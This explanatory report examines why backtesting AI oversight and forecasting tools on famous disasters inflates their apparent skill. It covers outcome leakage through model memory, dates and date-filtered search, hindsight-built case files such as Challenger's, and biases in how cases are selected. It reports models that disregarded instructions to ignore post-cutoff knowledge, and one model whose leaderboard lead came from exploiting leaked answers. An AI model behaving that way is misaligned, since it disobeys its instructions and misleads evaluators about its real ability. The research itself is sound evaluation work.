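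The same snapshots came in four versions.

| Version | What the model receives | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Date shown | Figures, date and other context that points to the period | Compared with "date only": the effect of the context |
| Date only | Figures and date | Compared with "date removed": the effect of the date itself |
| Date removed | Figures, without the date or the telling context | What the model does with the figures, including any period it recognises from them |
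| False date | Figures with a date 66 months away from the true one | Whether a crisis story follows the figures or the label |

The most striking evidence comes from showing models figures with false dates. A model that relied on the figures would have no special reason to predict a fall when shown a calm month labelled September 2008. Many models instead "transplanted" the crisis, predicting falls because of the false date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by their false dates than when he sorted them by their true ones. In the most affected models, the false year appeared in 86 to 100% of answers.

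The result shows that a date can produce a warning that the figures do not support, which is a serious fault in a test of whether a tool can find trouble in a file. It does not prove that the models used knowledge of what came next. Jia describes it as knowledge of the period, which need not include a memory of the outcome. An analyst who believed it was September 2008 would also have been gloomy, given the news at the time.

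Newer models were more susceptible. The date and the transplant both had a clear effect in all six 2026 models, four of the five 2025 models, and none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect of the date. Size does not explain the pattern. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models use a similar amount of computation per word, but the 2025 model showed no clear effect, while the 2026 model's predictions shifted by 23.7 points when it saw the date.

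Memory alone does not explain the effect of dates either. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, recalled the direction of past markets fairly well (68% correct), yet dates did not change its predictions. Jia could not identify what changed in training, and the newer models had also learned from more recent text. Whatever the cause, a clean result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

In the audit, the surrounding context accounted for 57% of the total shift for GPT-5.4-mini and the date for the rest, so a tester who compared only the full and stripped versions might have attributed all of it to the date. A check on one installation of a model also may not hold for another. When Jia ran the same Qwen model at a different numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

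*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) reports a simpler version of the experiment, run at the Bank of Russia. They gave three models the same growth, inflation and interest-rate figures with either the true date or February 2030, and told them to ignore all knowledge from less than three years before the true date. If the models had obeyed, their forecasts under the two dates should have matched. The forecasts differed for all three models, most visibly around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

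With the figures for November 2008, all three models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the true date than under the false one. Under the true date, DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its forecast by saying that interest rates were already historically low, which suggested a weak economy. When the same figures were dated 2030, it treated inflation as the greater danger. Someone who had read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect it, because it sounds like ordinary economic reasoning.

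### Removing names and dates

If names and dates cause the trouble, the obvious fix is to remove them. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested how well this hides a company. They removed names, stock symbols, people, dates and price movements from news about large US firms. They showed models 400 of these masked files, each with four candidate companies of similar size from the same sector.

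Commercial models picked the right company in 62 to 74% of cases despite the masking. A guess based only on how much news each candidate attracts would have been right 28% of the time. An open-weights model called Laya was right 32% of the time, so the masking worked on at least one model. The commercial models could often identify the company from the remaining details, since a drug approval or a number of stores may fit only one firm. The Challenger file would be even easier to identify, because a crewed launch, an unusually cold night and engineers worried about rubber seals are enough to recognize it with all names removed.

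Dates are also hard to hide. When Jia removed the date from the economic figures and asked models to supply it, GPT-5.5 named the correct year for every month up to the end of 2024. Claude Sonnet 5 named the correct year 95% of the time, but Qwen3.6-27B did so only 9% of the time.

A model can recognise a case without using its outcome in a forecast. Restoring the names did not improve the forecasts of the model that had recognised the most companies, and Laya's forecasts succeeded and failed in the same places as those of the commercial models. Dehkordi and colleagues therefore doubt that recognition drove their results, though they stress that they did not test memory directly. Their reassurance applies to everyday company news. A model that recognises a famous disaster almost certainly recognises its outcome too, because the outcome is why people wrote about it.

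Masking also removes useful evidence. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models predict credit-rating downgrades from company earnings calls held after the models' cutoff, so the models should not have known the outcomes. They still predicted better from full transcripts than from masked ones. For example, a plan to lay off 10,000 people may signal distress at a failing retailer but discipline at a profitable technology firm. Masking hides both the firm's identity and the number of layoffs, so the two plans look the same.

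An estimated 40% of the drop in performance after masking arose because the model cited different evidence or none, and the rest because it read the same passage differently. Such a drop is therefore ambiguous, since masking may have kept the model from recalling the case, removed evidence it needed, or both. The forecast temperature in the Challenger file, for example, helps to identify the case, but a reviewer also needs it to judge the risk.

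### What a stated cutoff is worth

For recent failures, a tester can look for a model whose knowledge stops before the event. Developers publish a cutoff for many models, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cutoff is meant to tell users the date after which answers may be unreliable. It does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

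Some models have information about events after their stated cutoff. *FinCutBench* used 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 to find the month when a model's accuracy settled at its lower level. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both reached that level in June 2026, which was four months after Sol's stated cutoff and two months after Astra's. Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Claude Haiku models reached it in the month of their stated cutoffs. Even a correct cutoff date doesn't show how gradually accuracy declines. Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025 and took about seven months to reach its lower level.

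Other models have less knowledge than their stated cutoffs imply. Jia found that two Gemini 2.5 models' memory of market outcomes ended seven to eight months before their stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events and found a larger gap in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose accuracy dropped in September 2023 despite a stated cutoff in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops in accuracy, in February 2023 and December 2024, and patchy knowledge in between. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 reflects only the second drop.

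If a model's training data runs past the stated cutoff, it may include the outcome of a case that the tester believes is safe to use. If the data stops earlier, the tester may discard usable cases or credit the tool with background knowledge that it lacks. A wide margin between the stated cutoff and the event protects against the first error. The version of ChatGPT that called FTX reputable in 2023 had a stated cutoff 14 months before the collapse, a margin far larger than any overrun measured here.

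Asking the model does not help much. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the measured drop. A model that answers "I don't know" may also know a good deal. *FinCutBench* tested GPT-6 Astra on questions from January to September 2026. The model abstained 96.4% of the time when it was allowed to, but was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose one of four answers. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew about 38% of the answers.

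Changing the wording of a prompt can also elicit information that a model otherwise leaves out of its answers. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that this may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

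The release date is a firmer limit on which events a model's weights can reflect, because developers rarely change the weights after release without giving the model a new version name. But the standing instructions that an operator adds to a model can include later facts. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's instructions for Claude named the president inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2024.

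### Checks to run on a famous case

Most of these findings suggest a check that a tester can run on a single case. The tester must repeat each check many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and must use the exact version and settings of the tool that people will use.

| Check | Sign of leakage | What a clean result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Give the tool only the name and date of the case, and make it choose the outcome from several options | It regularly chooses the true outcome | Details in the file may revive a memory that the name alone does not |
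| Ask for a list of risks from the name and date, without the file | Its main warning is the same as with the file | The tool may combine the file with what it remembers |
| Mask the file and ask which of several similar cases it describes | It picks the right one more often than a guess based on superficial clues would | The tool may have learned the lesson of the disaster without identifying it |
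| Keep the file but change its date | The warning appears or disappears with the date | The tool may recognise the case under both dates |
| Rewrite the file so that the famous cause is absent and another fault is present | It still warns of the famous cause | The tool may follow the file where it contradicts memory, and lean on memory where the two agree |
| Run a model released before the event | The older model misses the danger that the newer one flags | Later information may have reached both models through the file or the standing instructions |

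An apparent sign of hindsight can also have another explanation. Eliseev and Seleznev warn that changing the date may alter a model's output because the model reacts to dates in some unrelated way, or because it ignores later knowledge under one date but not the other. They tested for the first problem by giving the models a recent cutoff and comparing forecasts for various future dates. The forecasts varied somewhat, but usually much less than between the true and false dates. Similarly, an older model may miss a danger because it is less capable, not because it lacks hindsight. A fairer comparison also tests both models on cases that neither has seen, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek.

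For Challenger or Pearl Harbor, any current general-purpose model will almost certainly fail the first check, and no version predates the event. The tester therefore knows that the second premise is false and can use the other checks only to estimate how much the model's memory of the event contributed. If the tool gives the same warning without the file, the demonstration is no evidence that it can find such a danger in a file.

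None of the checks removes the hint in the request itself. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visit from a time traveller, whose choice of questions gives away something about the future. Someone who asks a model to review a particular shuttle launch from 1986 probably chose it for a reason, so the model can infer that something went wrong even if it remembers nothing about the launch.

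## Case files assembled after the event

The third premise is that the file the tester supplies resembles the information people had at the time. Files on famous failures seldom do, because the people who compiled them already knew which facts mattered. Even a model that has never processed an account of the disaster can therefore infer the outcome from the file.

### Signal and noise before Pearl Harbor

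Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the classic account of the problem. According to *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), a short profile by RAND, the research institute where she worked, her theory was that the United States missed the signals amid the noise. She used "signal" to mean evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy move, and "noise" to mean the competing evidence that obscures it.

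Noise in this sense includes plausible reports of events that never happened. In 1941 American officials also had reports suggesting that Japan would attack the Soviet Union. If it had, those reports would have been the signals and the ones about Hawaii would have been noise. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack because the attack determines which documents count as signals.

Wohlstetter wrote that American officials had lacked only the date, a precise list of targets and the ability to judge how desperate and daring Japan was. A case file titled "Pearl Harbor, December 1941" reveals the date and the target.

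Suppose an analyst received 2,000 reports in the autumn of 1941, 20 of them about Hawaii (the numbers are invented). A tester who collects those 20 and adds ten others for balance has raised their share from 1% to 67%. Even if every document is authentic and predates the attack on Pearl Harbor, the file is very different from what the analyst had to read. Adding more unrelated reports helps only if the tester can tell what seemed important at the time, which is hard for anyone who knows what happened.

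### What the Challenger engineers knew

The night before the Challenger launch is unusually well documented, so researchers can compare the information the engineers had with the information later writers said they had. In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Robison, Hoeker and Young reconstructed the engineers' position with their co-author Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had opposed the launch.

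Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two O-rings, rubber-like seals that had to keep hot gas in. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, were worried about blow-by, in which gas rushes past the first ring before it has sealed. After a flight in January 1985, they found grease burnt black around 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's. After a flight that October, they found a light grey trace around 30 to 40 degrees of the circumference. They had calculated the O-ring temperature for only these two launches, 53°F in January and 75°F in October.

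They also had the results of a simple bench test. An engineer squeezed an O-ring between two plates, moved the plates slightly apart and timed how long the ring took to close the gap. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

Other evidence was reassuring. Thiokol had fired four boosters on the ground with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F, and the seals had held, although a ground firing strains the joints for longer than a launch does. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the two shuttle losses, describes "mixed signals" before Challenger, with several clean flights following each incident. In the month before the launch, NASA closed the joint problem in its problem-reporting system.

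No one knew what caused the blow-by, either. It had occurred in different joints and at different positions around them. The engineers suspected the putty that protected the seals, because its composition had changed. They also suspected the leak test before each flight, because NASA had raised its pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Junker's (1998) statistics course notes list the higher pressure as a possible cause of the damage. In September 1985 Boisjoly listed data that might settle the matter, including the air temperature at every launch. He and his co-authors write that the engineers received none of it.

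On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a forecast of 26°F to 29°F for the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended that no shuttle fly below 53°F. They argued that the flight was outside their experience, but did not claim to have shown that cold caused blow-by, the leaking of hot gas past the O-rings. Thiokol's managers passed the recommendation on, then reversed it after NASA asked them to reconsider. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. It concluded that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

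A tester who rebuilds this case therefore has to choose whose file to use. The engineers' file contained a written recommendation not to launch. A tool given that file can advise against launching by repeating the recommendation, which is much easier than spotting the danger from the papers that reached NASA's top officials.

### The dispute over Tufte's chart

Edward Tufte, an authority on displaying data graphically, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that the Challenger engineers had the evidence and failed to show it. None of their 13 charts plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all the earlier flights, and 92% of the temperature data was missing. Tufte drew the scatterplot he thought they should have made. With the right chart or table, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Tog, in *Tog on Software Design*, states flatly that the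 slide "would have saved the astronauts".

The full data, listed in Simonoff (1999), cover 23 earlier flights with a temperature for each. O-rings were damaged on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because temperature was one of many possible causes. If someone had checked 20 irrelevant variables in the same way, the chance of finding at least one pattern as strong would have been about 8%.

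The pattern appears only when the flights without ring damage are included. The seven flights with ring damage launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and the warmest had two damaged rings, as many as the coldest.

Robison and colleagues reply that Tufte's chart uses data the engineers did not have. The engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two flights, and even the air temperatures they had requested would not have been enough. In January 1985 the air was 64°F at launch, but the O-rings were 53°F because the shuttle had stood for days in the cold. To calculate the other O-ring temperatures, the engineers would have needed the weather history of every launch.

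Robison and colleagues also object to both axes of Tufte's chart. The vertical axis is an index of damage that combines erosion, heating and blow-by, whereas the engineers feared that a ring would fail to seal at all. The horizontal axis, they say, mixes O-ring temperatures for two flights with air temperatures for the others. Tufte also treated the ground firings as barely relevant, but the engineers saw them as evidence that the seals could hold in the cold.

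The mixed temperatures matter little to the pattern. If the other figures are air temperatures, the January 1985 entry should be 64°F instead of 53°F. The four coldest flights are then at 57°F, 58°F, 63°F and 64°F, and all four still had damage. The objection that the engineers lacked the data is much more serious. Boisjoly had an obvious interest in making this objection, but he had already raised it before this dispute. Wujek (1995), in an engineering teaching case, reports him as saying that the data were unavailable before the disaster.

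Both sides can be partly right. The Presidential Commission plotted the launch temperatures within months, so the data could be recovered. *Case study*, a chapter in an online statistics text, quotes the Commission's conclusion that "a careful analysis of the flight history" would have revealed the link. That is a fair criticism of NASA and Thiokol as organisations, but it does not show that the people on the call could have drawn the chart that night. An oversight tool might have helped by collecting the temperatures from scattered records. To test for that ability, a tester would have to give the tool the scattered records and no hint about temperature, because a tool that receives the finished table only has to notice a pattern that somebody else has laid out.

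Later accounts can change what people believe was in the original file. The same chapter states that during the teleconference the engineers showed a plot of the damaged flights against temperature and left out the undamaged ones. They could not have drawn that plot if they had temperatures for only two flights. The Presidential Commission's report prints such a plot above one of all the flights, and later accounts seem to have mistaken the upper plot from the inquiry for one shown the night before the launch.

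A tester would naturally start with an official inquiry, but its report is also written after the event. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the Commission's report on the Challenger disaster and expected to find managers who had broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she instead found in the original papers at the National Archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures and that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used.

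| Item | On the night before the launch | In a file built from later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures of earlier flights | Calculated O-ring temperatures for two | A temperature for each of 23 |
| Temperature at launch | A forecast of 26°F to 29°F | One figure, such as 31°F or 36°F, depending on the account |
| Suspected causes of blow-by | Putty, leak-test pressure, faulty installation, cold | Cold |
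| Status of the joint problem | Closed in NASA's reporting system | Cause of the accident |
| Question for the reader | Is this flight too far outside experience? | Does cold damage O-rings? |

### What a later risk estimate proves

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk from the 23 earlier flights. They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form fits a curve

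log [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = α + β*t*

where *p* is the probability of O-ring damage at temperature *t*, and a negative β means that damage becomes more likely in the cold. They found strong evidence of such an effect. At 31°F, the launch temperature they used, they put the probability of a catastrophic failure of an O-ring in one of the joints between booster segments at 13% or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

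This estimate is good evidence that facts from before the launch pointed to a serious danger. With seven lives at stake and a delay as the alternative, a 13% risk was ample reason to wait. But a well-founded warning could have been modest, since even a correct analysis might have given the shuttle about a seven-in-eight chance of surviving this particular fault. A tool that forecast a 13% chance of disaster would have received a poor Brier score of 0.76 on this one launch.

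Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's analysis of the Challenger data is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the failure. They had the complete table of flight temperatures and O-ring damage, and they knew from the Commission to analyse temperature. They also had to extend the curve well beyond the data, because the coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, 22 degrees warmer than the launch. Running the same regression on the same table would show that an oversight tool can do statistics, but not that it would have requested the temperature data.

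### Seeking evidence and receiving it

A medical experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to have someone else choose the evidence. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) used 181 patient cases that a language model could diagnose correctly from the complete file. The model then started with only the patient's initial presentation and could request one piece of information at a time, such as a test result or a detail of the patient's history. A program returned at most one matching fact per request. After three requests, the model's diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases.

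For comparison, the model read the complete file except the diagnosis and ranked the most useful facts. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from the initial presentation and the top three facts, and was right in 73.5% of cases.

Part of this gap arose because many requests failed. About a quarter returned a fact the model already had, and 16% matched nothing in the file, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. Ling therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of facts in each case. Evidence picked from the completed file still led to the right diagnosis 63.0% of the time, against 33.1% for evidence the model had sought. Roughly three quarters of the original gap therefore remained.

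The choice of facts mattered more than their number. Given a single fact picked from the completed file, the model made the right diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, slightly more than the 52.5% it reached after twelve requests of its own. In nearly two thirds of cases, six requests did not uncover the fact that the model ranked first after reading the whole file. When a diagnosis was wrong, giving the model this missing fact corrected it far more often than giving it another fact from the same file.

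Awkward wording of the requests does not seem to explain the result. In 120 of the cases, Ling let the model choose from a menu of 103 types of evidence with the results hidden. The model scored 31.7% after three choices, no better than when it worded its own requests, compared with 75.0% when it was given the facts picked afterwards.

The exact figures are specific to this experiment. Ling identifies the model as GPT-5.5 in the main text but as DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendix, although the gap appeared in all four models tested in a smaller comparison. The program that answered requests matched words mechanically, so it may have refused some that a doctor would have understood. Ling also kept only cases that the model could solve from the full file, so the results don't cover cases where the full file would not be enough.

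Ling's study probably understates the problem with backtesting on a famous failure in one respect. Someone compiling a Challenger file already knows what happened, whereas whoever ranked the facts in the study did not know the diagnosis. The backtest also leaves out the work Boisjoly was doing in September 1985, when he had to decide what to ask for without knowing which answer would matter.

### Search results from after the decision date

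An evaluator can make a tool find its own evidence by letting it search the web with a date filter meant to exclude later material. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well such filters work on 393 forecasting questions that had already resolved. For each question, they collected about 100 pages from Google with the filter set to the day the question opened, and they did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome.

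At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including strong clues raises the figures to 71% and 81%. The ratings are imperfect but probably good enough for this purpose. They matched human ratings exactly for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the rest differed by only one grade.

The later information arrived by four routes.

- **Updated pages.** For a question asked in 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
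- **Links to other articles.** A news story from 2016 on the same subject had a box of related articles, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.
- **Telling absences.** A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave its last update as 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

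El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much these pages helped. They gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended.

| Pages supplied | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages that revealed the answer | 0.129 |
| Only pages with strong clues or the answer | 0.108 |

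Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so pages without leaks gave the model almost no help. A tester who saw only the score of 0.108 would have thought the model had a skill it lacked. But the experiment exaggerates how much leaks would affect an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer. The model also received those pages without the dozens of harmless ones that would normally surround them.

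A more reassuring result comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several language-model agents search for news and a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts. They estimated that only about 1.65% of the system's search results leaked later information. Before some final adjustments, its Brier score was 0.1159. The score rose to 0.1161 when they removed every response that an automated check had flagged, and to 0.1166 when they instead replaced the forecast with 50% for every question with five or more flags.

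A small share of leaking results can still affect many questions. If each result had a 1.65% chance of leaking, independently of the others, a question with 100 results would have an 81% chance of at least one leak. Bridgewater's automated check also missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 search records, so removing the responses it flagged did not remove all the leaks.

The stronger evidence comes from a test on questions that were still open, so no page could contain the answer. On the 64 questions that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it (lower is better). The sample is small, but it shows that search can improve forecasts without leakage. The system's agents could adapt each query to what they had already found, which may explain why search helped them while leak-free pages did little for the model in El Lahib and colleagues'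 experiment.

Bridgewater's reassurance also applies only to the system as configured. When Alur and colleagues switched its underlying model to gpt-oss-120b, 17% of the news queries leaked, and the leaks affected 57% of the questions in one of their benchmarks. The model scored 0.1076 on that benchmark, apparently beating every other model they tried, but they dismissed the result as "a mirage" because it had exploited the leaks better than the others. A tester who picks the best performer in a leaky backtest may therefore pick the tool that is best at finding leaked answers.

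Older cases leak more because publishers have had longer to update their pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. Challenger is an extreme case because the web did not exist in 1986, so every page about it, including scans of genuine documents, went online after the disaster. Boisjoly's memo of July 1985, in which he warned of "loss of human life", is easy to find because the shuttle was lost, while similar memos about parts that never failed presumably remain unpublished.

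For recent cases, a frozen corpus (a fixed collection of documents captured before the outcome was known) prevents pages from changing after the decision date. But El Lahib and colleagues point out that in one such system, the live search engine that ranks the stored pages may still favour those that later proved relevant.

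## Why famous failures are an unrepresentative sample, and what they can still show

Even if a tester found a model that knew nothing of the Challenger disaster, gave it exactly the papers the engineers had, and hid the outcome from the graders, the test would still use a launch chosen because it failed. The fourth premise requires that launch to resemble the cases the tool will review, but that resemblance is doubtful. A case becomes famous only if it ends badly, does a lot of harm and comes to light, and a tester then has to choose it over other cases.

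### Signs that disasters share with successes

Political scientists call it "selection on the dependent variable" when a researcher chooses cases by the result they want to explain. Geddes (1990) explains in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that someone who studies only fast-growing countries can learn what those countries have in common. That is "only half the information needed", because the researcher must also find out whether slow-growing countries lack it.

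Geddes's main example is the theory that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Many scholars had drawn this conclusion from studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose governments all kept tight control of labour during their years of fastest growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions that strike reasonably often) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

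Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory that repression promotes growth, since other influences could be masking a real effect, but the fast-growing countries alone could not have supported it.

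A designer who reads about famous disasters will keep finding the same warning signs, such as a tight schedule, a known fault that nobody fixed or an overruled expert. A tool that looks for these signs will flag most famous disasters. But if managers overruled an expert in nine out of ten disasters and also in nine out of ten successes, that sign is useless for telling them apart. The designer can't learn the second figure by studying only disasters.

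Studying only failures can also hide a useful warning sign. For example, the link between temperature and O-ring damage disappears if one looks only at the shuttle flights that had damage.

Geddes points out that a researcher can select on the outcome without meaning to. East Asian economies grew unusually fast, so anyone who chose countries from that region was in effect choosing them for their growth. A tester who wants well-documented cases may likewise select for failure by choosing projects that had a public inquiry, because governments rarely hold inquiries into projects that went well.

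### How clear-cut cases flatter a medical test

Severity matters because a tool may detect advanced problems much more easily than early ones. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have evaluated many diagnostic tests on both clear-cut cases and ordinary patients.

"Almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected", Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett write in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Their example is a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release. Levels were high in 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower in healthy people. Researchers hoped to use the test for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. But its accuracy fell sharply when they tried it on patients with earlier cancers and on people with other diseases of the gut. Doctors stopped using it to detect colorectal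 cancer and kept it only for monitoring patients already diagnosed.

Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978) used this test as one of two examples of early optimism that better patient selection might have prevented. The problem, now known as spectrum bias, affects both the group with the disease and the group without it. Leaving out patients with mild disease raises the test's sensitivity, and leaving out people with similar-looking conditions lowers its false-alarm rate.

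Researchers usually measure the inflation with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Across 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, those that compared known patients with a separate control group produced ratios about three times as high as those that used ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For example, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make it look like a test with a sensitivity of about 87% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

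Later evidence is less clear. Among 487 further evaluations, designs that compared severe cases with healthy people inflated the odds ratio by a factor of 4.9, but only five evaluations used such a design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The same data showed smaller but more certain effects for two practices that also occur in backtests. Collecting data after the event inflated the ratio by a factor of 1.6, and selecting patients instead of taking them as they came inflated it by a factor of 1.5. In a third analysis, of 705 evaluations, using a separate control group had no clear average effect, and results varied widely between tests. The odds ratio may also hide some of the bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a bias that pushes sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions can leave the ratio almost unchanged.

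AI tools can have the same problem. In *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, Oh and Lopez-Jimenez (2021) used records from 258,607 patients to study an algorithm that detects severe narrowing of a heart valve from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. One version was developed on patients who had either severe narrowing or none. When tested on similar patients, it detected 84% of severe cases and raised false alarms for 16% of patients without narrowing. When tested on the full range of patients, including those with milder narrowing, it detected 83% of severe cases but raised false alarms for 27% of the other patients. A test on severe cases alone would not have shown this increase in false alarms.

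Oh and Lopez-Jimenez call the effect modest in this example, and it can be smaller still. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a review of AI tools that look for broken bones in scans, reports an average sensitivity of 0.89 in selected groups of patients and 0.85 in unselected ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The medical figures are therefore a reason to ask how an oversight tool performs on less obvious cases, but they don't provide a standard correction that a buyer could apply to it.

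A tester can avoid much of the bias by choosing better comparison cases. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. They drew smaller samples of patients with and without a clot from this group, and used these to estimate the accuracy of two tests. The estimates were very similar to those from the full group, because doctors had also suspected a clot in the patients who didn't have one. For Challenger, the equivalent comparison would be with launches where engineers raised a serious objection and the shuttle returned safely.

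### Failures that nobody discovered

Some failures, such as a shuttle explosion, are obvious to everyone, but many become known only if somebody exposes them. The list of known cases therefore depends on who was looking and what they could see. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied heavily on employees, the media and industry regulators, rather than on the more obvious candidates: investors, auditors and the main securities regulator, the SEC. Concern for reputation seemed to give most people little reason to expose a fraud, but it did motivate journalists in large cases.

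A tool that looks for complaints from employees should do well on a test on known frauds, partly because such complaints are one of the ways frauds become known. It might do much worse on frauds at companies where no employee knew or dared to speak.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, the same three economists (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) searched them for the next big fraud. The economists counted the frauds that had begun before this scrutiny and came to light during it.

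The estimate needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If so, the share of frauds that people normally detect is

share detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, that would imply that people normally detect a third of frauds. The actual estimate was also 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

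Dyck and colleagues checked the first assumption with eight measures of misconduct or its likelihood, and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients had been worse. The second assumption is probably false. If some frauds escaped even the extra scrutiny, people normally detect less than a third. The estimate also varies with the definition of fraud, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. Most of these frauds are only alleged, because the companies settled before a verdict.

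Undetected failures also contaminate the comparison group. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Out of 1,000 such companies, about 100 would commit fraud, and about 33 of those would be caught. A tester would label the other 67 sound, along with the 900 that committed no fraud. If a tool correctly flagged one of the 67, the tester would record a false alarm, making the tool look less accurate than it is.

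#### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 projects are heading for failure, 200 with flagrant signs and 800 with subtle ones. An oversight tool catches 95% of the flagrant cases and 40% of the subtle ones. Without the tool, people eventually discover 80% of the flagrant failures and 20% of the subtle ones. That is 320 of the 1,000, close to the share in the fraud study. Half of the discovered flagrant failures become famous, but only one in 16 of the discovered subtle ones does.

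| Cases in the test | Flagrant | Subtle | Cases the tool catches | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous failures | 80 | 10 | 76 + 4 = 80 | 89% |
| All discovered failures | 160 | 160 | 152 + 64 = 216 | 68% |
| All failures | 200 | 800 | 190 + 320 = 510 | 51% |
| Failures nobody else discovers | 40 | 640 | 38 + 256 = 294 | 43% |

The tool is the same in every row. A buyer who saw only the famous failures would expect it to catch nearly nine in ten failures, but it catches about half of all failures. It does worst on the failures that nobody else would discover, where a second check would be most useful.

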